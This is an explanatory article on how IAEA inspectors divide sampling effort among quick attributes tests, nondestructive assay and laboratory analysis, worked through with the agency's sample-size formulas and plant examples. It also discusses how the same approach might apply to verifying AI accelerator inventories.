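# Dividing inspection effort between cheap and costly tests, from IAEA safeguards to AI chips

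## Defects, samples and the chance of catching a cheat

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. A state under safeguards reports how much uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds and where. IAEA inspectors visit its reactors, fuel plants and stores and compare the reports with what they find. They can rarely apply their best method to every item, so they draw random samples and divide each sample among tests of very different cost. They check many items quickly, measure fewer carefully with an instrument, and take material from only a handful for laboratory analysis.

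Researchers have proposed similar inspections for AI accelerators, so that states could check one another's compliance with an agreed limit on AI development. An AI accelerator is a processor designed for training and running AI models, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), and a large site can hold 100,000 of them. Three checks would roughly correspond to the nuclear ones. Sighting means looking at an accelerator or its server and matching the serial number to the declared list. A powered test means switching the accelerator on and checking its identity and performance. A teardown means opening the chip or board in a laboratory and examining its structure, which usually destroys it. Whether teardowns could be as rare as nuclear laboratory analyses depends on the probability argument that allows those analyses to be rare.

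### What inspectors do with a declared inventory

The operator of a nuclear plant gives inspectors a declared inventory, which lists the items it holds and the amount of nuclear material in each. The items may be fuel assemblies, single rods, cans of plutonium powder or steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Inspectors sort the list into strata, groups of similar items that they sample as one population. They then count the items, test them with their own instruments and compare the findings with the operator's records, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

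Inspectors must allow for cheating by the state itself, which can remove material however it likes. Their method therefore doesn't depend on how the material is removed, as M. T. Franklin points out in *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2009), the course book of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA). It relies on the fact that once material has gone, either the operator's books no longer balance or some item holds less than its record shows. Inspectors need to find only one such anomaly to raise an alarm and set off further checks.

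Measuring everything with the best method would give a cheat the least chance of escaping detection, but the IAEA does not have the time. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of about eleven days per site. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets.

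Chemical analysis is especially slow. With the transportable COMPUCEA system, samples don't have to go to a distant laboratory, but an analyst still has to dissolve about 5 grams of uranium in nitric acid, dilute the solution, and record three X-ray spectra of 1,000 seconds each and three gamma-ray spectra of 2,000 seconds each, according to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). By the IAEA's approximate figures, inspectors carried out 1,983 inspections in 2009 and laboratories analysed 539 samples of nuclear material, about one sample for every four inspections.

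Seals save inspectors a good part of the effort. After verifying a container that the plant will probably not need before their next visit, inspectors can close it with a seal that shows tampering. If the seal is intact when they return, they do not have to measure the container again. IAEA inspectors verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

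This sampling checks only the items a state has declared. Undeclared material belongs to no stratum, so no sample size will find it. The IAEA looks for it by other means, such as wiping surfaces inside plants and analysing the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

In IAEA terms, an item has a defect when its declared and measured content differ by more than measurement error can plausibly explain. The IAEA classifies defects by size. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing, as when a can is empty or a dummy replaces a fuel assembly. In a partial defect, some of the material is missing and some remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. One bias defect yields too little material for a weapon, but a cheat who takes a little from hundreds of items over a long period can collect as much as one who empties a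 few.

Each size of defect needs its own kind of test. Inspectors find an absent item by counting. They detect an empty or substituted item with an attributes test, which answers a yes or no question, such as whether the item emits radiation in the expected range. Checking a seal is also an attributes test. To simplify their calculations, planners often assume that an attributes test never errs.

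A yes-or-no test for radiation is little help in finding partial defects, such as a can with half its material missing, so inspectors use a variables test, which measures a quantity and compares it with the declared value. They usually do this by nondestructive assay, which measures nuclear material from outside the item by its gamma rays or neutrons, sometimes together with weighing. Its relative uncertainty is roughly 1 to 10 percent, depending heavily on the item. The IAEA's target values are the relative standard deviations that inspectors and plant laboratories should achieve under ordinary conditions. The target is 1.1 percent for a can of plutonium oxide in a neutron counter, and 6.7 percent for the enrichment of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride measured with a handheld gamma monitor through 12.5 millimetres of steel. For depleted uranium hexafluoride behind 16 millimetres of steel,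 some instruments achieve only about 20 percent.

Errors of that size hide bias defects. To find them, inspectors take a small sample from the item, such as a single fuel pellet or 5 to 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride, for destructive analysis, which means chemical and physical analysis in a laboratory. The relative uncertainty is roughly 0.1 to 1 percent. The standard titration for pure uranium compounds, for instance, has a target value of 0.14 percent. This accuracy is useful only if the sample represents the whole item. Samples of sintered fuel pellets do, to within about 0.05 percent. For dirty uranium scrap, sampling alone adds a random error of about 10 percent, so the laboratory's precision is of little use.

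### How many items a cheat must alter

The sample size needed depends on how many items the cheat has falsified, which depends on how much material the cheat wants. The IAEA's reference amount is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This figure allows for losses in conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass.

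| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Planners start with a goal quantity M, the smallest total diversion the inspection is designed to detect, which is commonly one significant quantity. If each item in a stratum holds an amount x, a cheat who empties items completely must falsify at least r items to divert M, where r is M/x rounded up to a whole number. For a store of 1,000 cans with 400 grams of plutonium in each and a goal quantity of 8 kilograms, r is 20.

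### The sample-size formula

Let N be the number of items in the stratum and n the number that inspectors draw at random, without putting any back. They miss the cheat altogether if every one of the r falsified items lies among the N − n items that they leave alone. A particular falsified item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, N − 1 other items remain, n of them in the sample, so the next falsified item escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). The argument repeats until it reaches the last falsified item. Multiplying the r factors gives the exact non-detection probability, written β:

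β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − r + 1))

This is the hypergeometric distribution, the one that applies to draws without replacement, for the case of zero falsified items in the sample. When r is small compared with N, the factors are almost equal, and the product is close to

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r

Taking the r-th root and solving for n yields the formula that the IAEA uses, with the result rounded up:

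n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Suppose inspectors at the store of plutonium cans accept a 10 percent chance of missing the diversion, so β = 0.1. The twentieth root of 0.1 is 0.8913. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.1087, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 108.7, so they must check 109 cans.

The approximation is conservative, because every factor after the first in the exact product is slightly smaller than 1 − n/N, which makes the real chance of a miss slightly lower than β. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr of the IAEA showed that in all cases relevant to safeguards the exact calculation gives the same sample size or one up to three smaller. For the cans it gives 108. They recommend the exact version where samples are expensive, which makes sense for laboratory analysis but hardly matters for a quick radiation check.

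How large β may be is a policy choice. The IAEA commonly works with three verification levels, called low, medium and high, which stand for detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The formula gives these sample sizes for a stratum of 1,000 items:

| Falsified items (r) | Low (0.2) | Medium (0.5) | High (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 370 |
| 20 | 12 | 35 | 109 |
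| 100 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

Inspectors need the most checks when a single item holds the whole goal quantity. They must then check nine items in ten to reach the high level. When a cheat has to alter 100 items, 23 checks are enough.

The share of items to be checked, 1 − β^(1/r), does not depend on the stratum size N. If the store held 10,000 cans and the cheat still needed only 20 of them, inspectors would again have to check 10.9 percent, now 1,088 cans. If the number of falsified items instead grows with the stratum, the number of checks levels off. With 2 percent of the items falsified, the high level takes 69 checks in a stratum of 100, 109 in a stratum of 1,000 and 115 in a stratum of 10,000, and never more than 116. The number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the inventory when the goal quantity is fixed, but hardly grows in large inventories when the goal is a fixed share of the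 inventory.

Real plants have several strata, but a cheat gains nothing by taking a little from each, as Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty show in their chapter of the ESARDA volume. Inspectors size the sample in every stratum as if the whole goal quantity came from there, with the same β throughout. A cheat who takes half the goal quantity from each of two strata has to falsify only half as many items in each, so he escapes detection in each with probability β^(1/2), about 0.32 when β is 0.1. He must escape in both, and the probability of that is 0.32 times 0.32, or 0.1 again. The result holds for any split, because the exponents always add up to one. The IAEA first arrived at the formula by a rule-of-thumb argument of this sort. Avenhaus and Canty also derive it as the solution of a game in which the operator picks the falsification that is hardest to detect and the inspector picks the sample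 sizes that make detection most likely.

### Selecting a falsified item and recognising it

So far the calculation has assumed that inspectors recognise a falsified item whenever they test one. The IAEA distinguishes selection probability, the chance that the sample contains at least one falsified item, from identification probability, the chance that the test shows a falsified item to be falsified. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors both draw a falsified item and recognise it.

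Identification probability depends on how the missing fraction compares with the measurement error. Suppose the combined operator and inspector errors have a relative standard deviation of 5 percent, and inspectors treat any shortfall of more than three standard deviations, here 15 percent, as a defect. If the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors will detect a 30 percent shortfall 99.9 percent of the time, a 15 percent shortfall half the time, and a 5 percent shortfall about 2 percent of the time. Lowering the limit would catch more defects but also cause more false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. The IAEA generally holds the false alarm probability to around 1 percent. A laboratory method with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent lowers the three-sigma limit to 0.9 percent, which makes a 5 percent shortfall easy to detect.

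An imperfect test weakens the whole inspection. If p is the identification probability, each falsified item now escapes with probability of about 1 − pn/N, because inspectors may either not draw it or draw it and be fooled. The formula for the non-detection probability becomes

β ≈ (1 − pn/N)^r

If the cheat in the 1,000-can example has filled the 20 empty cans with a dummy material that fools the inspectors' instrument half the time, the 109 checks that should have given a 90 percent chance of detection give about 67 percent. The IAEA uses the verification level to set the sample size but does not treat it as a guarantee, because the achieved detection probability can be lower. Inspectors can make up the difference by testing 218 cans instead of 109, or by using a better instrument on some of the cans.

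### Sampling plans

Which of these remedies is cheaper depends on the tests available, and the IAEA has several standard plans for choosing. In an optimized plan, inspectors fit the sample sizes to the maximum number of measurements of each kind they can make during the visit. A two-stage plan is for items inside larger units, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. Inspectors sample the baskets first, then their contents. A follow-up plan determines how many more items to check after the original sample turns up a defect.

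The nested plan matters most for dividing effort between cheap and costly tests. The IAEA describes it as "distributing the total sample size among two or three different verification methods" while keeping the number of the most precise measurements as small as possible. The sample-size formula fixes the total for the stratum. Inspectors then use a quick test for gross defects on most of the sample, a nondestructive assay for partial defects on some of it, and destructive analysis for bias defects on the rest. They need to analyse only a few items in the laboratory because a cheat who takes only a little from each item must alter many items.

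## A uranium fuel plant with three kinds of test

In 1982 the IAEA published a statistical manual for its inspectors, with a plan for inspecting a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The plant's feed, the material that comes in for processing, forms a stratum of 12,000 items. Each contains 20 kilograms of uranium, for a total of 240 tonnes. The goal quantity M is 1,500 kilograms of uranium, which at 5 percent enrichment would contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235, one significant quantity. Inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing a diversion of that size, so β is 0.05.

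Inspectors use a quick attributes test to look for gross defects and an accurate variables measurement, on fewer items, to look for partial defects. To look for bias defects, they pool the accurate measurements in a statistical test, which can reveal losses too small to detect in any single measurement.

### From 470 quick tests to 96 accurate ones

A cheat who empties items needs 1,500/20, or 75 of them. The sample-size formula then gives

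n = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.9

so inspectors test 470 items. The test can be crude. An inspector may tip a container to feel whether it weighs about what it should, or hold a gamma-ray instrument against it to check that the uranium inside has roughly the declared enrichment. If inspectors find a defect, they may estimate how much it changes the plant's material balance, or give the operator a chance to correct the records before another visit.

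A cheat who knows about the quick test will leave enough uranium in each item to pass it. The IAEA describes the test by its detection threshold, the smallest missing fraction that it reveals. Tipping a container might reveal that more than half the content is gone, a threshold of 0.5. For an instrument that gives a reading, the IAEA suggests a threshold of four times the relative standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements. A standard deviation of 5 percent thus gives a threshold of 20 percent. For planning, the IAEA assumes that the test always catches a loss above the threshold and never catches one below it. The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since the instrument would catch many losses of 15 or 18 percent.

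Under a 20 percent threshold, the most a cheat can take from an item without failing the quick test is just under 4 kilograms. To reach 1,500 kilograms he has to do this to 375 items. Inspectors now need a test that recognises a missing fifth, but they have five times as many falsified items to find:

n = 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/375)) = 95.5

They make 96 accurate measurements. These usually consist of a weighing, a sample of the material and a chemical analysis.

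### Why subtler theft needs fewer tests

For small samples the formula reduces to a simple product. If f is the fraction that a cheat takes from each falsified item, then

n ≈ −ln β × (Nx/M) × f

For β = 0.05, the first factor is almost exactly 3. The second, Nx/M, is the number of goal quantities in the stratum, here 240,000/1,500 = 160. When f is 1, the product is about 480, slightly above the 470 given by the full formula. When f is 0.2, it is 96. If a test were accurate enough to limit a cheat to taking 1 percent of each item, the next test would need 5 items.

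The number of accurate measurements needed therefore depends on how good the cheap test is. If inspectors had only the tipping test, with its threshold of 0.5, a cheat could take half of each of 150 items, and inspectors would have to apply the accurate test to 238 items instead of 96. Lowering the quick test's threshold by one percentage point saves roughly five accurate measurements. Inspectors apply the quick test 470 times, so a better quick instrument lowers the total cost if each point it takes off the threshold adds less than about a hundredth of the cost of an accurate measurement to each quick test.

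The saving also depends on the thief's gain being proportional to the amount he takes. If he takes only a fifth of the uranium in each can, he has to steal from five cans to get one can's worth. But when altering a single item gives the cheat its whole value, however well he hides the alteration, r stays the same and the accurate test has to cover as many items as the quick one. An AI accelerator with a well-disguised substitute chip inside might be such an item.

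The same calculation can produce very small samples. The manual's second example is a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium. One stratum holds 360 items of powder, each containing 0.375 kilograms of plutonium, and the goal quantity is 8 kilograms. With β at 0.05, inspectors need 48 quick tests and, if those tests have a threshold of 4 percent, only 3 accurate measurements. The IAEA recommends a working minimum of about three accurate measurements per stratum regardless of the calculation, because a single comparison of the operator's and inspector's values provides little information.

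### The D statistic

If a cheat took 1,500 kilograms evenly from all the material in the uranium plant's seven strata, each item would lose 0.3 percent of its content, which is 60 grams out of 20 kilograms for a feed item. Based on the error figures in the IAEA's example, the difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements of one feed item has a standard deviation of about 0.15 percent. A test that raises an alarm only at three standard deviations would usually miss a 0.3 percent loss.

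To detect such losses, inspectors subtract their own value from the operator's for each item in the sample, average the differences, and multiply by the number of items in the stratum. The result, called the difference statistic or D, estimates how much the operator's records misstate the content of the whole stratum. If eight feed items fell short of their declared values by an average of 125 grams, the projected shortfall for 12,000 items would be 1,500 kilograms. Inspectors then combine the D values of all strata, counting some with the opposite sign, because a cheating operator gains by understating what came into the plant and overstating what left it or remains in store.

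D covers only theft hidden by false records. A cheat may also take material and leave the records true, and then the books don't balance. Accountants call the imbalance material unaccounted for (MUF). It is the opening inventory plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing inventory. In the manual's illustration, a plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. Someone removes 100 units after inspectors have verified the opening inventory. If the operator truthfully records a closing inventory of 600, MUF is 100 and D is 0. If he records 700, MUF is 0 and D is −100. If he hides 20 units in the shipments and 30 in the closing inventory, MUF is 50 and D is −50. MUF minus D is 100 in every case, so inspectors can use it to test for both kinds of theft.

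### How many samples D needs

Two sorts of error affect D. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel as the sample grows. Systematic errors, such as those of a badly calibrated balance, are the same for every measurement in a group and do not cancel. Let S be the random standard deviation of D for a single sample and σ the systematic part. With n samples,

standard deviation of D = √(σ² + S²/n)

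The inspectors raise an alarm when D exceeds a limit that errors alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To detect a true diversion of M with 95 percent probability, M has to lie a further 1.645 standard deviations above the limit. M must therefore equal 3.29 standard deviations of D. Solving for n gives

n = S² / ((M/3.29)² − σ²)

In the uranium plant S is 1,390 kilograms and σ is 296 kilograms, so for M = 1,500 the formula gives 17 samples. The IAEA gets 39, or 40 after rounding within strata, because it does not rely on the simple formula's assumption that the cheat took the same amount from every item. If he falsified only some items, D also varies with which of them the inspectors draw. The IAEA allows for this by multiplying the random variance under diversion by four, which it regards as a reasonable upper bound. When it plans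 with MUF minus D and a 2.5 percent chance of a miss, this factor raises the sample from 15 to 37.

Inspectors divide the total number of samples among strata in proportion to each stratum's random error, which minimizes the variance of D for that total. The feed stratum receives eight. Eight samples would probably miss a cheat who took 4 kilograms from each of 375 feed items, since the chance of sampling even one of those items is about 22 percent. The IAEA therefore calculates a sample size for each of the two tests in every stratum and uses the larger, which is 96 for the feed. The same measurements then serve both tests.

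### The floor under D

The denominator of the formula falls to zero when M equals 3.29σ, which is 974 kilograms in the uranium plant. By the simple formula, inspectors would need 43 samples to detect a diversion of 1,200 kilograms and about 410 to detect 1,000 kilograms. No number of samples would be enough to detect 900 kilograms. Taking more samples shrinks the random part of the error, but the systematic part stays at 296 kilograms.

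The uranium plant's goal quantity is well above its floor, but the mixed-oxide plant's is not. The mixed-oxide plant has a systematic error of 4.9 kilograms of plutonium, which puts its floor at about 16 kilograms, twice the goal quantity of 8 kilograms. The IAEA found that even very large samples would leave a 50 percent chance of missing a diversion of 8 kilograms. With MUF minus D as the test and a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, 427 samples would detect the goal quantity 45 percent of the time. The manual also compares that plan with an inspection of the same plant that used 287 samples and 653 weighings. Both had a 17.2 percent probability of detecting a hidden diversion of 5 kilograms.

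Only better measurement can lower this floor, and the example suggests that this is hard. The IAEA splits systematic error into short-term and long-term parts. Even if inspectors eliminated the short-term part, the floor in the mixed-oxide plant would still be about 12 kilograms.

Loss of the goal quantity is harder to detect in larger plants, because measurement error grows with the amount of material while the goal quantity stays fixed. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) modelled low-enriched uranium plants with yearly throughputs of 200, 400 and 600 tonnes. Their goal quantity was 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 2,500 kilograms of uranium at 3 percent enrichment. The standard deviation of MUF was 596 kilograms in the smallest plant, 1,189 in the middle one and 1,781 in the largest. A test on MUF alone with a 5 percent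 false alarm rate would detect the loss of 2,500 kilograms about 99, 68 and 40 percent of the time. Reardon and colleagues concluded that detection through MUF minus D tends to fall below the planning goal unless the plant is small or the measurements are very good.

Reardon and colleagues also found that the weak points were particular materials. Sampling and analysis of fuel pellets had a random error of 0.12 percent and a systematic error of about 0.1 percent. For scrap, the figures were 2 and 1.6 percent. Once the operator has sealed pellets into rods, inspectors can no longer take pellets for laboratory analysis and must measure the rod from outside, with random and systematic errors of 1 percent each. They judged that inspectors probably could not detect partial or bias defects introduced after the pellet-loading station without additional measures such as surveillance. Raising the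 inventory from 34 to 81 percent of annual throughput had little effect on detection, because errors in measuring the flow of material dominated the total error.

### Combining the tests

Inspectors in the manual's plan run the item tests and the balance test together, so a cheat needs the mix of methods that gives him the best chance of escaping all of them. The IAEA looked for that mix by trying different splits of the goal quantity. In the uranium plant, the cheat does best by taking 1,050 kilograms through large or medium falsifications and removing 450 kilograms without changing the records. His chance of escaping detection is then about 7 percent, not far above the 5 percent for which the inspectors planned the item tests.

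In the mixed-oxide plant, with a β of 0.2 for the item tests, the cheat's best course is to take all 8 kilograms without falsifying anything, and he escapes 59 percent of the time. The quick tests are stronger than they need to be. The IAEA calculated that their β could rise to about 0.34 before the cheat would gain by falsifying items. That would cut the number of item tests by about a third without improving his chance of escape. More checking with cheap instruments cannot make up for a test that is weak against small losses, because the cheat will take the material that way instead.

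When the IAEA tested D and MUF separately instead of testing MUF minus D, the cheat's best chance of escaping detection rose to at least 9.5 percent in the uranium plant and 77 percent in the mixed-oxide plant.

According to Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, some of the IAEA's later sampling plans leave out the pooled test and assume only item-by-item tests. In these tests, inspectors judge each difference separately. Krieger and Avenhaus analysed two alternatives, using only the overall difference, D, and using D in addition to the item tests. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* examines whether the second alternative would let inspectors take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability, because D is better at finding bias defects.

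Error figures in Burr et al. (2016) show the size of the effect. In their example, inspectors check a stratum of 200 items, and the numbers correspond to about 1 kilogram of plutonium per item. The inspectors' instrument has a random error of 5 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent, and the operator's errors are smaller. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false alarm rate takes 22 measurements with D.

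Suppose the cheat takes 40 grams from each of the 200 items. The item-by-item test, with its limit at three standard deviations, would detect any one of these losses about 1 percent of the time. Over 22 items, the chance of at least one alarm is roughly 25 percent, against 95 percent for D. If the cheat instead takes everything from eight items, both tests miss the theft when none of the eight is in the sample, and a sample of 22 includes at least one of them only about 61 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching this second kind of theft, inspectors would need to check 63 items, but a quick test of each would be enough.

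Item tests on the same visit are also not quite independent, because the measurements share a systematic error. If the instrument reads high that day, every shortfall looks a little smaller. Burr et al. account for this by first calculating the chance that the sample contains a given number of falsified items, then the chance that all of them pass, given the shared error.

Planners have to estimate measurement errors from earlier measurements, so the sample sizes they calculate are only rough. In simulations by Burr et al., the true required sample size was 22. When planners estimated the errors from two past inspections with two paired measurements each, their calculated sample sizes had a root-mean-square error of 12.9. With five inspections of 100 measurements each, more than an inspectorate could normally collect, the error was still 6.3.

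### Seven strata, one goal quantity

The feed is one of the uranium plant's seven strata, and the IAEA sizes the sample in each as if all 1,500 kilograms had been taken from that stratum. The table gives the quick tests and the samples for D from the IAEA's example. The column for partial defects applies the feed's 20 percent threshold to the other strata.

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Quick tests for gross defects | Accurate tests for partial defects | Samples for D |
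|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feed) | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 96 | 8 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 96 | 8 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 67,730 | | 994 | 203 | 40 |

If inspectors use the larger number from the last two columns in each stratum, they make 216 accurate measurements and 994 quick ones for 67,730 items. The first two strata receive nearly all the effort because they hold 479 of the 502 tonnes.

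When a cheat spreads the theft over several strata, the chance of detection in any one of them can be low. But he has to escape in all of them, so his chances of escape multiply, as in the two-stratum case of Avenhaus and Canty. In one of the IAEA's examples, the cheat takes 600 kilograms from each of the first two strata, 120 from the third, 80 from the fourth and 100 from the seventh. His chances of escape in those strata are 30, 30, 74, 85 and 78 percent, and their product is 4.4 percent. Two other ways of dividing the 1,500 kilograms gave 4.9 and 4.3 percent. The results are a little below 5 percent because inspectors round every sample size up.

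The protection also covers mixtures of gross and partial defects. If the cheat gets part of the goal quantity by emptying some items and the rest by taking a fifth of the material from others, the exponents still add up to one, as long as inspectors plan both tests with the same β.

Neglecting a single stratum undoes much of this. The IAEA considers a cheat who gets 60 percent of the goal quantity by falsifying items and the rest by other means. With β at 0.05 everywhere, his chance of passing the item tests is 0.05^0.6, or 17 percent. If inspectors are short of time and let β rise to 0.5 for the quick test in one large stratum, he can take the whole 60 percent there, and his chance of passing rises to 66 percent.

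The three quick tests in stratum 3 matter even though the stratum holds only 1,200 kilograms, less than the goal quantity. Without them, a cheat could take all 1,200 kilograms at no risk and would need only 300 more from the feed. The chance of detecting him through quick tests would then drop from 95 to about 45 percent.

### Why the cost of a measurement drops out

Measurements cost more in some strata than in others, so it seems natural to make fewer of the expensive ones. The IAEA examined this idea using the game between cheat and inspector that Avenhaus had analysed, with a fixed budget for the inspector. Game theorists call the solution minimax because the inspector makes the cheat's best chance of escape as small as possible.

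When measurements cost the same in every stratum, the solution for stratum k is very nearly

n_k = −ln β × N_k x_k / M

where N_k is the number of items in the stratum and x_k the content of each. This is the same product as before with f equal to 1. For the first two strata it gives 479 and 477 quick tests, against 470 and 475 from the ordinary formula, and for the others the same numbers.

The solution does not change when the costs differ. The cost per measurement enters the inspector's budget, but for a given M and β it cancels out of the sample sizes, because the cheat can choose where to steal. In this approximation, his chance of escape depends on the number of tests per kilogram in the strata he steals from, so if one stratum has fewer than the rest, he will take everything from there. Suppose a test in stratum 2 costs ten times as much as elsewhere, and the inspectors halve the 475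 tests there and spend the savings on the feed. The cheat then takes all 1,500 kilograms from stratum 2, and his chance of escape rises from 5 to 22 percent, however many tests the inspectors add to the feed. They do best by keeping the number of tests per kilogram equal in every stratum.

If the budget is too small, inspectors have to reduce all sample sizes in the same proportion, which raises β for the entire plant.

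The result holds under fairly strong assumptions. The cheat can reach every stratum and knows, or guesses, how thoroughly inspectors check each one. Each stratum has a test that always detects a falsified item. A kilogram is worth the same to the cheat wherever he takes it, and the goal quantity is small compared with the plant's total material. If material in one stratum, such as dirty scrap, were harder to turn into a weapon, inspectors might reasonably accept a higher β for it. The IAEA now makes such distinctions between materials and states. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), it sets higher detection goals, and so spends more effort, where a state could divert sensitive material such as plutonium or high-enriched uranium and quickly complete the remaining steps to a weapon.

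The minimax result also covers only how to divide one kind of test among strata. It does not determine which tests inspectors should use within a stratum, a choice that depends heavily on cost. Using the accurate test on all 470 sampled feed items would find every gross and partial defect that 470 quick tests and 96 accurate ones find together. Inspectors prefer the combination only because the accurate test is more expensive.

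### Items that differ in content

All these sample sizes are based on the average content of an item. Real items vary, and a cheat would start with the fullest ones to reach the goal quantity with fewer falsifications. Inspectors who plan with the average overestimate r and draw too few items.

Suppose that half of the 12,000 feed items held 30 kilograms and the other half 10. The average would still be 20, so inspectors would still test 470 items. But a cheat who emptied only the heavier items would need 50 of them instead of 75, and the chance of detecting him would fall from 95 to 86 percent. To restore the 95 percent chance with one common sample, inspectors would have to test 698 items. If they treated the two groups as separate strata, the formula would give 349 of the heavier items and 119 of the lighter ones, 468 in all, about as many as in the uniform case.

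In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) began with this simple form of the problem, in which item weights cluster around a few values. They went on to strata whose weights scatter more generally, with no clean split, and derived adjusted sample sizes for a specific diversion strategy. They worked at the IAEA and noted that its usual formula assumes equal weights, which is generally wrong to some extent.

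Almost three decades later, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, still described equal item masses as the working assumption. They modelled each item's mass as a random variable and assumed that the operator would collect one significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. The number of falsified items then varies between strata even when the average mass stays the same, so they calculated the expected sample size to measure inspection effort and the expected selection probability to measure effectiveness.

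Variation affects D as well. Measurement errors usually grow with the amount measured, so a few heavy items contribute a disproportionate share of the error. In an example by Burr et al., the items' true contents had a relative standard deviation of 50 percent, and the standard deviation of D was 15 percent higher than under a model that ignored the variation. That raises the smallest loss D can reliably detect by the same 15 percent.

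### From the plant to the laboratory

An accurate measurement of the kind the manual describes takes several steps, each with its own error. The inspector weighs the item and takes a sample from it, and a laboratory determines what share of the sample is uranium. In the IAEA's example for the uranium plant, the laboratory analyses nearly every sample twice. Averaging the two results reduces the laboratory's random error but does not correct for an unrepresentative sample or a faulty balance.

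IAEA inspectors send most of their samples abroad, mainly to the IAEA's own Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. It has one laboratory for nuclear material and another for environmental samples, and belongs to a network that, by the IAEA's 2025 account, includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. The IAEA organises the collection, transport and analysis of samples, and tracks each stage to find delays. It also has the laboratories measure the same materials and compares their results, because a bias in one laboratory would enter D as a systematic error.

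Two arrangements let inspectors analyze samples on site instead of shipping them away. At Rokkasho in Japan, the IAEA jointly runs a laboratory for nuclear material collected there. At enrichment plants, inspectors use the COMPUCEA system. The IAEA also values this system because it gives earlier warning if a plant produces uranium at an undeclared enrichment.

IAEA inspectors collected 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023, according to the agency's figures, only slightly more than the 539 that laboratories analysed in 2009. They also took 600 environmental samples to look for undeclared activities. They made 3,136 inspections and other verification visits in the field that year, or five to six for each nuclear material sample. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 such visits at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. In 2026 it sought support from states for priorities including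 faster and more reliable sample analysis.

If each of the 216 accurate measurements in the uranium plant required a laboratory analysis, the plant would need 38 percent as many samples as inspectors took worldwide in 2023. The 40 samples for D would equal 7 percent. Inspectors therefore look for an instrument with accuracy between that of the quick test and the laboratory, which can find partial defects without removing material from the item.

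## A spent-fuel pond with three instruments

Operators of light water reactors, the most common type, keep spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, in a pond at the reactor. The spent fuel contains plutonium that a state could extract for a weapon. Inspectors can reach the assemblies in the pond, but not after the operator has loaded them into dry storage casks. The IAEA therefore wants a high detection probability before then.

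*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many assemblies inspectors should check with each of three instruments. All three work from outside the assembly, so no material goes to a laboratory. The most accurate instrument is slow, and the plans show how often inspectors still need it.

### What each instrument can see

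Radiation from spent fuel makes the surrounding water glow with Cerenkov light, much of it ultraviolet. The Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device (ICVD) is a viewer that an inspector points down into the pond to judge whether an object glows like spent fuel, and it keeps no record. The Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device (DCVD) is a camera linked to a computer, which analyses the image for signs that some of the fuel rods are missing.

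Passive gamma emission tomography (PGET) uses a ring-shaped underwater instrument. The operator lifts an assembly into the ring, two banks of gamma-ray detectors rotate around it, and software reconstructs a cross section that shows the individual rods.

| Instrument | Smallest loss it recognises | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer (ICVD) | All the rods | 3 seconds (7 for an inexperienced inspector) |
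| Camera (DCVD) | 30 percent of the rods | 1 minute (2 for an inexperienced inspector) |
| Tomograph (PGET) | 0.38 percent of the rods, which means one rod | 5 minutes, plus 2 to place the assembly |

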